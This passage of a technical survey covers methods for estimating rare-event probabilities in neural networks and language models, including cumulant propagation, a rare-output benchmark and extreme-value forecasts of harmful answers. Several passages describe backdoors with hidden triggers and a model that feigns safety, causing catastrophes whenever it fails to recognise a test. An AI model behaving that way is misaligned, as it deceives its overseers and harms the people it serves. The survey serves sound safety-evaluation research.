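*The QCD phase diagram and statistics friendly distributions* (Koch, Bzdak and colleagues, 2020) also rebuilds the distribution from its factorial cumulants, using a series like Gram–Charlier that starts from a Poisson distribution. Four cumulants did not reproduce the second mode, six came very close, and eight gave a curve almost identical to the original. The second mode is about 2.5 standard deviations from the first, so the rule log(1/α)/log d gives 6.3, which roughly agrees with these results.

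STAR later measured the fifth factorial cumulant at this energy, and *Search for the QCD Critical Point in High Energy Nuclear Collisions* (2022) reports that it is consistent with the two-component prediction for the most head-on collisions. This supports the fit only weakly, because it tests just one more cumulant. Koch and colleagues had also warned that collisions sorted into the wrong class could produce a second component. According to *The phase structure of QCD* (2026), models without a critical point reproduce the overall energy dependence of STAR's newer data reasonably well, which weakens the original reason for expecting two phases.

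### Tracking the trigger itself

A third remedy is to track the trigger B as well as the output X. The covariance of X and B is 8p(1 − p) and the variance of B is p(1 − p), so their ratio is 8, the full size of the jump, however small p is. These two second-order quantities are therefore enough to find the jump, which isn't apparent from the cumulants of X alone until the seventh.

Experiments that break molecules apart in repeated shots use a similar idea. Physicists compute joint cumulants of the fragment counts to find which fragments come from the same break-up. *Statistical theory of cumulant mapping in an imperfect apparatus* (2024) examines a rare type of break-up that produces one fragment found in no other. The true signal and the false one caused by noise are then both proportional to the probability τ of the rare break-up, so their ratio does not fall as the break-up becomes rarer.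 However, the variance of the cumulant is also proportional to τ, so the relative error for N shots still behaves like 1/√(Nτ). Even with a unique fragment, experiments must therefore observe the rare break-up many times.

With a neural network, we can sometimes avoid that by finding the parts that the model combines to detect the trigger. In Hilton's illustration, three neurons each detect one detail of the input, such as the president's name, and the model behaves badly if all three fire at once. Suppose each fires on one input in a hundred. Then 10,000 draws measure each rate to within about 10%. If the neurons fire independently, multiplying the rates gives p = 10⁻⁶ with an error of about 17%, even though the sample almost certainly contains no input that sets off all three. Direct sampling would take 100 million draws to estimate p to within 10%.

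This result assumes that the three neurons fire independently. If they always fired together, p would be 1%, or 10,000 times higher. Counting how often pairs fire together would reveal a dependence that strong, but a weaker one could go unnoticed because independent neurons would produce only about one joint firing per pair in 10,000 draws.

Someone also has to find the three neurons first. Hilton says there may be no efficient way to tell whether a model contains a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone planted. He expects that a method for estimating the backdoor's probability might need advice that points to the backdoor.

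## Tail estimates for random neural networks

Hilton's hidden trigger is one case of a more general problem. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes it for a model M and a catastrophe detector C, a second program that outputs 1 if M's output would cause large-scale harm and 0 otherwise. The task is to estimate

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for inputs x drawn from a distribution D,

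without having to find an input that sets off the detector.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest building a doomsday device. Testers could search for inputs that lead to such a suggestion and retrain the model on them, but they may find none even if some exist. ARC therefore treats the testers' search as the distribution D. The probability above is then the chance that a single attempt finds such an input, which can be positive even if the testers never find one.

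A rough estimate might be enough, because ARC expects a model that only pretends to be safe to cause catastrophes far more often than a safe one. Such a model would cause them deliberately whenever it failed to recognise a test. But ARC does not yet know how to build a detector that catches a reasonable share of catastrophes and that a useful model would almost never set off.

If the detector is also a neural network, C(M(x)) is the output of one larger network. ARC's approach models the distribution of the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. The simplest version assumes the activations are normally distributed at every layer. It starts with the mean and covariance of the inputs, updates them at each layer, and ends with a probability that the output is 1. ARC reported that its experiments with this approach had not yet beaten importance sampling.

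### Cumulant propagation

In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu introduced cumulant propagation, which extends the normal approximation to higher cumulants. Wu and colleagues apply it to multilayer perceptrons, which alternate between linear and nonlinear steps. A linear step multiplies the activations by a weight matrix W, and a nonlinear step applies an activation function g to each resulting number separately. They usually take g to be the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The network's width, n, is the number of neurons in each layer.

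The network's weights are drawn at random once and then kept fixed. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the aim is to compute the average output over all inputs without running the network on any of them.

The method uses joint cumulants, which extend covariance to more than two variables. The second-order joint cumulant κ[X_a, X_b] is the covariance, and κ[X_a, X_a, X_a] is the ordinary third cumulant of X_a. The linear step is exact. If Z = WX, then

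κ[Z_i, Z_j, Z_k] = Σ W_ia·W_jb·W_kc·κ[X_a, X_b, X_c],

summed over all a, b and c. The other orders follow the same pattern. At width 256, a layer has 2.8 million distinct third-order joint cumulants and about 410 billion of sixth order, so the calculation has to stop at some order m. Stopping is reasonable for a wide random network because each Z_i is a sum of many terms with random weights and is therefore close to normal.

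The nonlinear step expands g in Hermite polynomials. If a neuron's input Z has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expansion is

g(z) = Σ (c_k/k!)·σ^k·He_k((z − μ)/σ),

where c_k is the average of the k-th derivative of g under a normal distribution with the same mean and variance. Averaging over Z gives

E[g(Z)] = c_0 + c_3·κ3/6 + c_4·κ4/24 + …

For a ReLU whose input has mean 0 and variance 1, c_0 is 0.399, c_3 is 0 and c_4 is −0.399, so the average output is about 0.399 − 0.0166·κ4. If the input is the difference of two exponential waiting times, rescaled to variance 1, then κ4 = 3 and the formula gives 0.349, compared with an exact average of 0.354.

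### Why the basic version fails

The covariance of two neurons after the nonlinear step also has a series. If the inputs Z_i and Z_j are jointly normal with covariance s, it is

c_1·c_1′·s + c_2·c_2′·s²/2 + c_3·c_3′·s³/6 + …,

with the unprimed coefficients for neuron i and the primed ones for neuron j. In a wide random network, s is typically of order 1/√n for two different neurons, so the first term is nearly enough. For two ReLU neurons with unit variance and s = 1/16, which is 1/√256, it is 2% too low.

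Setting i = j in the same series should give the variance of one neuron. But s is then 1, and the first term is 0.25, while the true variance is 0.341. This 27% error is the same at every width, and it carries through the next linear step.

Wu and colleagues fix this by treating repeated neurons separately. They expand powers of g as well as g itself, and call the resulting quantities power cumulants. For m = 2, the calculation for one layer is:

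1. Replace the mean vector μ with Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ with WΣWᵀ.
2. For each neuron i, take a normal variable Y with mean μ_i and variance Σ_ii. Compute the averages a_i of g(Y), b_i of g(Y)², and c_i of the derivative g′(Y).
3. Set the neuron's new mean to a_i and its new variance to b_i − a_i². Multiply the covariance of each pair of different neurons i and j by c_i·c_j.

The algorithm makes a second adjustment when m is odd. Cumulants of order m + 1 in which every neuron appears an even number of times are too large to ignore, so the algorithm tracks their sum as a single extra number. For m = 1 this is the total variance of the layer, and for m = 3 it is the sum of κ[X_i, X_i, X_j, X_j] over all i and j.

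Wu and colleagues prove that, with both adjustments, the mean squared error of the estimated average output falls like 1/n^m for polynomial activation functions, and they observe the same rate for ReLU networks with four hidden layers. When they removed both adjustments, the error no longer decreased with width, and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

Storing the cumulants of third and higher order in a compressed form reduces computation by another factor of n. When ε² is at most of order 1/n², this version reaches a mean squared error of ε² with computation proportional to n/ε², whereas sampling needs n²/ε². At width 256, the compressed versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*,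 the code is often slower than sampling in running time because the team made no serious attempt to optimise it.

### A threshold at the end

Wu and colleagues turn an average output into a tail probability by replacing the last ReLU with a threshold function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that the input exceeds 3.

Applying the Hermite expansion to a threshold gives a familiar formula. Let the input have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and let z = (3 − μ)/σ. The coefficient c_0 is the normal tail probability 1 − Φ(z). The derivative of the threshold function is an infinitely narrow spike of area 1 at 3, so c_1 is the height of the normal density there, and the later coefficients come from the derivatives of that density. The definition of the Hermite polynomials then gives

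c_k·σ^k = He_(k−1)(z)·φ(z) for k ≥ 1.

The third-cumulant term in the formula for the average, c_3·κ3/6, therefore becomes (γ1/6)·He_2(z)·φ(z), the skewness term of the Gram–Charlier tail formula. The c_0 and κ4 terms match as well, but the skewness comes from the network's weights instead of from data. With m = 3, the algorithm computes a separate skewness for each output but only one fourth-order number, so any kurtosis correction uses an average over the layer.

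The estimate is very sensitive to skewness this far into the tail. At z = 4.64, where the normal tail is 1.7 × 10⁻⁶, a skewness of 0.02 raises the estimate by a third, and a skewness of −0.07 makes it negative.

### The rare-event test

Wu and colleagues tested this on networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, the first three with ReLUs and the last with the threshold. They set m = 3, which takes about as much computation as running the network on N = 5,695 random inputs. They used 205 random seeds and grouped the results into seven ranges of true probability, each covering a factor of ten. For each range, they divided the root-mean-square error by the root-mean-square probability, so an estimate of zero always scores 100%.

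The table ranks cumulant propagation and the four baselines for probabilities below 1/N, which is 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

| Rank | Method | How it estimates the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cumulant propagation | Computes cumulants from the weights and passes them through the threshold |
| 2 | Sampling with cumulant extrapolation | Estimates the mean, variance and third cumulant of the threshold's input from samples, then passes them through the threshold in the same way |
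| 3 | Sampling with Gaussian extrapolation | Estimates the mean and variance from samples and uses the normal tail |
| 4 | Zero | Always answers zero |
| 5 | Plain sampling | Reports the fraction of samples above the threshold |

Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% at a probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, which is 100 times smaller than 1/N (4.6 standard deviations for a normal variable). It remained more accurate than every baseline until the probability was about 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N (5.5 standard deviations). For still smaller probabilities, no method was clearly more accurate than estimating zero.

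The baselines help explain the result. Gaussian extrapolation was about equally inaccurate whether the mean and variance came from samples or from cumulant propagation, so most of its error came from leaving out the higher cumulants. Cumulant extrapolation includes the third cumulant but estimates it from samples. For a nearly normal variable, 5,695 samples give the skewness a standard error of √(6/5,695) = 0.032. At z = 4.64, a skewness error of that size changes the estimate by about 54% of the normal tail probability. Cumulant propagation has no sampling noise, so it can use a skewness too small to estimate reliably from the samples.

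This is an advantage for the same amount of computation, but the test leaves out importance sampling, which ARC had earlier failed to beat. Random networks are also a favourable case for the formula, because the input to the threshold is a sum of 256 terms with random weights. That sum is close to normal, and there is no reason to expect it to have a rare mode like the one in the previous section, which the formula would miss.

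### Random weights instead of random inputs

Many results about wide networks are for a fixed input and random weights, whereas Wu and colleagues fix the weights and draw the inputs at random. Nica and Ortmann (2026) study random weights in *Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks* and show how much including a fourth cumulant improves the normal approximation.

Suppose we know the activations of the previous layer. A neuron's input is then a sum of fixed numbers multiplied by independent normal weights, so it is exactly normal. Its variance S depends on those activations, which change when someone redraws the earlier weights. Over all weights, the neuron's input is therefore a mixture of normal distributions with different variances. Its odd cumulants are zero, and its fourth cumulant is 3·Var(S). For a ReLU network with a single input vector, scaled so that the neuron's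 variance is 1, the fourth cumulant after ℓ hidden layers is

κ4 = 3·[(1 + 5/n)^ℓ − 1].

Nica and Ortmann approximate the density by the fourth-order Gram–Charlier density with zero skewness, which they call para-Gaussian. They measure accuracy by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a fixed depth, this distance is of order 1/n for the normal approximation and 1/n² for the para-Gaussian. Their theorem also covers the joint distribution of several neurons on several inputs.

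The proof expands the average of any bounded function around the mean of S. The first-order term vanishes because deviations from the mean average to zero, the second-order term gives the He_4 correction, and the rest is of order 1/n². Including all cumulants up to order 2p is expected to improve the rate to 1/n^p.

Total variation is an absolute measure, so a small distance says little about the relative error of a rare event. A very small network shows the difference. Take a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons and no nonlinearity. With random weights and one fixed input, the output has exactly the distribution of five exponential waiting times minus five others, rescaled to variance 1. The earlier sections give its tail:

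| | Normal approximation | Para-Gaussian approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Density at the mean | 7.7% too low | 0.8% too low |
| Probability of exceeding 6.32 | 6,600 times too low | 170 times too low |

The correction removes about nine tenths of the error at the centre, but the tail probability is still wrong by a factor of about 100. Nica and Ortmann also found the largest differences in the tails when they simulated a linear network of width 32. They drew about 4.2 million samples and treated any histogram bin with fewer than 100 as having too little data, so they could not test very rare events.

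Even an accurate para-Gaussian tail would give only the probability that a newly drawn network exceeds a threshold on one particular input. ARC's catastrophe-detector problem requires a different quantity, the fraction of inputs that set off the detector for one given network.

### Deep and narrow networks

Both kinds of approximation get worse with depth. In Nica and Ortmann's formula, κ4 is about 15ℓ/n when ℓ/n is small, so each layer adds roughly the same amount. At width 100, κ4 passes 4 at the eighteenth layer, and the para-Gaussian density becomes negative in places. When depth and width are similar, every order of the expansion matters, and no finite number of cumulants is enough. If depth and width grow together, the variance S for a single input approaches a log-normal distribution, which is not uniquely determined even by all of its moments.

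Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error of cumulant propagation grows no faster than (L/n)^m for a network with L hidden layers of width n, which roughly matches their experiments. Sampling error does not grow with depth. In networks with eight hidden layers of width 256, their compressed algorithms did worse than sampling once m reached 4.

ARC has made this weakness the subject of a public contest with AIcrowd, a machine-learning competition platform. Participants receive the weights of random ReLU networks and estimate the average activation of each final neuron within a fixed amount of computation. They may use any method, including sampling. The warm-up round used eight-layer networks of width 256, and AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced an increase to 32 layers.

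Sampling did well at that depth. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in the first phase tended to be variations of sampling. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's summary of the published entries written with a language model's help, reports that the gain from the organisers' third-order method fell from 46-fold at four layers to 1.3-fold at 32, where the method was also unstable. According to one entry, errors in the estimated means neither grow nor shrink as they pass through the layers, so they accumulate across the network.

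The census also describes a team that combined the two approaches by using propagated means as control variates, which are quantities with known averages that help cancel the random error in a sample. Applying this at the sixth layer improved their sampler 2.39-fold. The accuracy of the propagated means limited the improvement.

For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower, with width 1,024 and 16 layers, to help cumulant-based methods. This lowers the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. If the conjecture holds, the bound on the third-order method's error falls by a factor of 512. Submissions close on 17 October 2026.

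The contest measures how well methods estimate average activations, not tail probabilities, so plain sampling's success there does not carry over to events too rare to appear in the sample. But cumulant methods also need accurate means and variances, and small errors in these matter more for tail probabilities than for averages. At z = 4.64, a 1% error in the standard deviation changes the normal tail probability by about 22%.

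Narrow networks cause a similar problem. Wu and colleagues found that tracking more cumulants can increase the error at small widths, much as adding terms to an asymptotic series can. They do not know whether a method that avoids sampling can match sampling when the width is fixed and the required error shrinks toward zero.

### Trained networks

A detector of real catastrophes would have to work on trained networks, whose weights are no longer independent random numbers. Second-order propagation has had some success in training. Wu and colleagues report that Fischer and others used it in 2022 to train small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

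They also trained a network with hidden layers of width 8 to imitate a random one of width 16, using gradient descent on a loss computed by second-order propagation. This worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on random samples. They suggest this may be because their accuracy guarantees hold only for random weights, and training changes the weights.

The eventual aim is to train models to avoid events that never occur in the training samples. Ordinary training cannot respond to such an event, but an estimate of its probability computed from the weights would still change with them, so gradient descent could reduce that estimate.

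Training can make particular high-order cumulants important. Suppose six neurons fire together much more often than they would by chance, but the neurons in every smaller group of them are independent. The dependence then appears in one sixth-order joint cumulant out of the 410 billion in a layer of width 256. An algorithm that stops at third order would miss it, and tracking every sixth-order cumulant would take far too much computation.

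The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to give the algorithm "advice" about which of these higher-order terms to track, and to update the advice after each training step. ARC compares the problem to a proof by induction. The results for random networks are part of the base case, because every network starts with random weights. A method for updating the advice would be the inductive step, which ARC expects to be much harder.

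The advice might be a more structured distribution over weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. This would amount to a compressed description of the weights. ARC doubts that the idea works exactly as stated, because a model might begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its own weights. The algorithm might then need a compressed description of that function's output instead of the weights.

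## Rare outputs of language models

Trained language models are a harder test for tail estimates than random networks, because their activations may not stay close to normal after training. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, built a benchmark from three small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. (Gabriel Wu is not the Wu of the random-network study.) They replace the catastrophe in ARC's problem with an event that a computer can check immediately, which is the model producing a particular rare word as its next word.

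### The benchmark

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To continue a text, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Wu and Hilton always take the token with the highest logit, so the output depends only on the input, which they draw at random. For a target token t, the task is to estimate the probability that t has the highest logit.

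The study uses eight hand-written input distributions, and in each one the tokens at different positions are independent. One produces random hexadecimal strings, another Spanish words at their usual frequencies, and another fragments of Python code that end in a colon. The models have one, two and four layers. Each has 512 activations at each position and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens.

To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A normal variable exceeds its mean by at least 4.3 standard deviations with probability 10⁻⁵, and by at least 6.0 with probability 10⁻⁹. Each estimation method could run the model about 65,536 times. In a plain random sample of that size, even a target with probability 10⁻⁵ appears only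 0.66 times on average, so the estimate is usually zero.

### Four estimators

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) uses two cumulants. For each sampled input, it records the gap between the logit of t and the highest logit. If the gap has mean μ and standard deviation σ, a normal curve puts the probability that t wins at Φ(μ/σ), where μ is negative. Wu and Hilton actually used

exp(c1 − (c2·μ/(σ + c3))²) + c4,

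which has the shape of the normal density instead of its tail. They chose the four constants for each distribution to fit the true probabilities of its targets, which no one would know in practice.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) makes new activations out of old ones:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the 512 activations just before the final linear step, which turns them into logits.
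2. Whiten the activations: subtract their mean and multiply by a matrix that makes the coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1.
3. Find the shortest whitened vector for which t wins. If the activations were normal, this would be the likeliest one that outputs t.
4. Split each whitened activation into a part a along that vector's direction and a remainder b.
5. Pair every a with every b, including those from different inputs, and report the fraction of pairs for which t wins.

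This gives 4.3 billion pairs, as many as the brute-force sample has inputs. Counting the pairs where t wins is quick because, for each b, the winning values of a form a single interval.

Pairing helps most when a and b contribute equally to the event. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with two independent standard normal variables. If the event occurs when a exceeds 10, pairing doesn't help, and seeing the event takes about 1/p samples. If it occurs when a + b exceeds 10√2, which is just as rare, about 1/√p samples are enough. For p = 10⁻⁹ that is about 32,000, which is within the budget.

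The other two methods are importance samplers, which search for inputs that produce t. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) multiplies the probability of each token at each position by e^(s/T), where s estimates how much that token raises the logit of t and T is a tuning constant. This is exponential tilting with parameter 1/T. ITGIS treats positions separately, so it can miss inputs that produce t only through a combination of tokens. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) tilts the probability of the whole input by e^(logit/T) and samples from the resulting distribution with a random walk that changes one token at a time.

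### Losses by model size

For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton use the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − log(p/q) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate q equals the true probability p, and it depends only on the ratio of the two. An estimate ten times too high gives a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low gives 6.7. An estimate of zero gives an infinite loss, so the estimates from QLD and the importance samplers are first passed through a curve of the form A·x^C + B, fitted to the true probabilities of all targets except the one being scored.

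The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. Wu and Hilton also report squared errors of the logarithm, which the last column shows as a typical error factor for the largest model.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers | Typical error factor, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 | 14 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 | 12 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 | 9 |
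| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 | 7 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 | 5 |

The two-cumulant fit lowers the loss by only 3% to 5% compared with giving every token the same probability. In two of the 24 combinations of model and distribution, it does slightly worse than this constant estimate. Wu and Hilton note that far fewer than 65,536 inputs are enough to estimate μ and σ accurately, so sampling noise doesn't explain these results.

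This failure is worse than a Gaussian tail that is always too light by the same factor, such as a thousand, because the fitted constants could correct that. They cannot correct the estimates if tokens with similar values of μ/σ have very different probabilities, and the small improvement suggests that this is common. One possible cause is that some tokens rank first only on a few unusual inputs, which form a rare mode.

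QLD does better on average, but its advantage over the constant shrinks from 32% with one layer to 18% with four. For the four-layer model, it does worse than GLD on three of the eight distributions. ITGIS also gets worse as the models grow, but MHIS does not. Wu and Hilton think larger models depend more on combinations of tokens, which MHIS can find.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like QLD even though the importance samplers gave more accurate estimates. An importance sampler fails if the inputs that cause the event are too hard to find, as with Hilton's hash trigger. Training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate is also essentially adversarial training, which searches for bad inputs and trains on them. Training a model to lower an estimate like QLD's would be a new kind of training.

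### Uncorrelated is not independent

When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of the importance samplers. The effect of an uneven split between a and b would shrink as the sample grew, so they attribute the plateau to the assumption that a and b are independent.

Whitening sets the covariance of a and b to zero, but independence requires every joint cumulant that involves both to be zero, including κ[a, a, b, b]. If a and b are jointly normal, the higher joint cumulants are zero anyway. Otherwise, combining a from one input with b from another can produce pairs that never occur. For example, treat b as a single number, and suppose that (a, b) is equally likely to be (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) or (0, −√2). The covariance is zero. If t wins when a + b exceeds 2, it never wins. But QLD also pairs a = √2 from one input with b = √2 from another,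 so it estimates the probability at 1/16.

Recombination can also underestimate the probability of events that do happen. Suppose that a and b are both zero except on one input in 10,000, where each is independently a large positive or a large negative number with equal probability. They are again uncorrelated. Both are large and positive with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, but recombination gives (5 × 10⁻⁵)² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 10,000 times too low.

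In the benchmark, QLD's errors are mostly overestimates and are largest for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), who report this pattern in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, attribute it to the failure of independence, since language-model activations have heavy tails and outliers that can remain after whitening.

### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu propose an alternative based on multilevel splitting, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. Let s be the gap between the logit of t and the highest of the other logits, so that t wins when s reaches 0. For rising levels L1, L2 and so on up to 0,

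P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L1) · P(s ≥ L2 | s ≥ L1) · P(s ≥ L3 | s ≥ L2) · …

In 2019 Webb and colleagues applied this to image classifiers by making small changes to the image. Text does not allow small changes, so Parulekar and Liu change the activations instead. Their algorithm starts with 2,000 whitened activations from real inputs and repeats three steps:

1. Set the next level at the 60th percentile of the current gaps, or at 0 if that is lower, and multiply the running estimate by the fraction of activations at or above it.
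2. Discard the activations below the level and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each one by 900 small random steps, rejecting any step that falls below the level.

Since about 40% survive each round, a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 23 rounds.

Parulekar and Liu have the random steps follow a distribution whose coordinates are independent Student t variables with five degrees of freedom. The algorithm therefore estimates how often t would win under that distribution, not under the real inputs. They acknowledge that the method still assumes independent coordinates. With the scale of 1 that they list, each coordinate also has variance 5/3, whereas the whitened activations have variance 1.

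The choice of tail matters a great deal for some inputs. For 12 target tokens on hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model, Parulekar and Liu counted the estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low:

| Distribution of the activations | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 5 | 10 | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates at least 1,000 times too low | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

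The choice made little difference on English words and Python fragments. The hexadecimal result is a second piece of evidence against two-cumulant fits, here for the activations rather than the logit gap, but it is based on only 12 tokens.

### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

The Itakura–Saito loss can only score an estimate of zero after Wu and Hilton's adjustment, which uses true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu score the raw estimates with a more general rule,

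loss = ∫ (x − p)/(x + ε)^α dx, integrated from p to q,

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the loss finite at q = 0. They multiply each loss by p^(α − 2), so that an error of a given factor costs about the same at every p. With ε = 0, setting α = 0 gives half the squared error and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. At α = 1.5, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor cost the same, and a higher α makes underestimates more expensive:

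| Error factor | α = 1.5, either direction | α = 2, too high | α = 2, too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 16 | 3.6 | 94 |
| 1,000 | 59 | 5.9 | 992 |

For each α, this is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimises the expected loss by reporting the expected value of p.

On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the average losses are:

| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
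|---|---|---|
| Multilevel splitting | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,500 |
| QLD | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,000, 860 |
| ITGIS | 225, 443, 707 | 84,000, 338,000, 538,000 |
| MHIS | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

Multilevel splitting has the lowest loss when the loss penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, though with two layers QLD's loss is nearly the same. QLD has the lowest loss when underestimates are penalised more. Splitting estimates are centred closer to the truth but vary more from token to token, so a few are far too low, and these account for most of the average loss at α = 2. QLD's estimates are biased upward, so they avoid most of these penalties.

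Multiplying every splitting estimate by a constant might narrow QLD's lead. Suppose the true probability p is log-normally distributed around the estimate, with a typical error factor of ten. The expected value of p is then 14 times the estimate, so multiplying every estimate by 14 would minimise the expected loss at α = 2. Parulekar and Liu did not test this correction. Their results show that QLD's raw output is safer where underestimates are harmful, but not that it contains more information.

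The importance samplers ranked at the top in Wu and Hilton's comparison but rank at the bottom here, largely because they often find no input that produces t and return zero. Wu and Hilton's fitted curve replaced those zeros with a sensible small number. Here, at α = 1.5, the penalty for a zero is about 30 if p is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if p is 10⁻⁵, and both figures depend on the choice of ε. QLD also improved when Parulekar and Liu fixed a bug in the search for the shortest winning vector. Wu and Hilton had mentioned minor bugs in that routine but did not expect them to matter.

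The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are uncertain. At a probability of 10⁻⁹, the brute-force sample contains about four occurrences, which gives a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded tokens with fewer than 20 occurrences, splitting no longer beat QLD for every model at α = 1.5. Splitting's advantage is on rare tokens, and QLD was more accurate for the two larger models at probabilities above about 5 × 10⁻⁷. Splitting also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD for each token.

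### Forecasts from extreme-value theory

A developer may care more about the worst case among millions of user queries than about one event's probability. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast that worst case from a small set of test queries. They sample the model's output at random, so each query has its own probability p of producing a harmful answer, and they aim to predict the largest p among n future queries.

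They convert each p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory studies the largest values in big samples and shows that, under fairly general conditions, the far tail takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, for which the logarithm of the tail probability is nearly a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) ≈ c − kψ for large ψ.

They fit c and k to the ten highest test scores and extend the line. The score exceeded by one query in n is then (log n + c)/k. (Their printed formula has the wrong sign before the constant.) So −log p shrinks as a power of n. If the top query in 100 has p = e⁻²⁰ and the top query in 1,000 has p = e⁻¹⁴, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by 0.7. The top query in 100,000 would then have p = e^(−6.9), or about one in a thousand.

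The method assumes that test queries and future queries come from the same distribution and that the ten highest test scores already lie on the straight part of the tail. A test set of 1,000 queries would usually miss a one-in-a-million trigger, so the fitted line would not reflect it.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance and used up to 1,000 of them to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. For most of this work they computed the probability of one specific harmful answer, or of a keyword in it, because they could calculate these directly from the model's token probabilities, however small they were.

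Their baseline is another two-cumulant fit. It uses the mean and standard deviation of all the test scores and assumes the scores are normally distributed.

| | Gumbel tail | Normal fit to the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in log₁₀ of the largest p | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, and 2.4 is a factor of 250. The normal fit usually underestimates the danger, as it did for the gamma variable. The Gumbel forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must be off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Each line is fitted to only ten points, so a few unusual test queries can change a forecast considerably.

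### What nobody has tested

None of these works reports a tail estimate based on the third or higher cumulants of a trained language model of any size. The closest example on a commercial model is the normal fit by Jones and colleagues, which uses two cumulants and describes how risk varies between queries rather than the activations inside the model. None of the language-model tests include cumulant propagation.

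A first step would be to add skewness and kurtosis to GLD, which can be computed from the samples it already uses. For a nearly normal gap and 65,536 inputs, the standard error is 0.01 for skewness and 0.02 for excess kurtosis. In the Gram–Charlier formula at z = 6, these errors change the estimate by 34% and 97% of the normal tail, respectively. Both changes are small compared with GLD's typical error factor of 12, so sampling noise would not rule out an improvement, but four cumulants may not capture the real shape of the gap.

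The benchmark is narrow. Parulekar and Liu say their findings are untested in models with more than four layers. Both studies use independent input tokens and a single output token, while a real catastrophe would probably involve a long answer or a series of actions. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, GLD and QLD could handle realistic inputs without changes, since they need only samples.

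The direct evidence so far for whole answers from larger models comes from importance sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often five open models give a harmful answer to a fixed query. They alter a model's activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model and reweight the answers. Their estimates match those from plain sampling but use 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They checked the estimates against 10,000 plain samples per query, which is too few to confirm probabilities far below 10⁻⁴.
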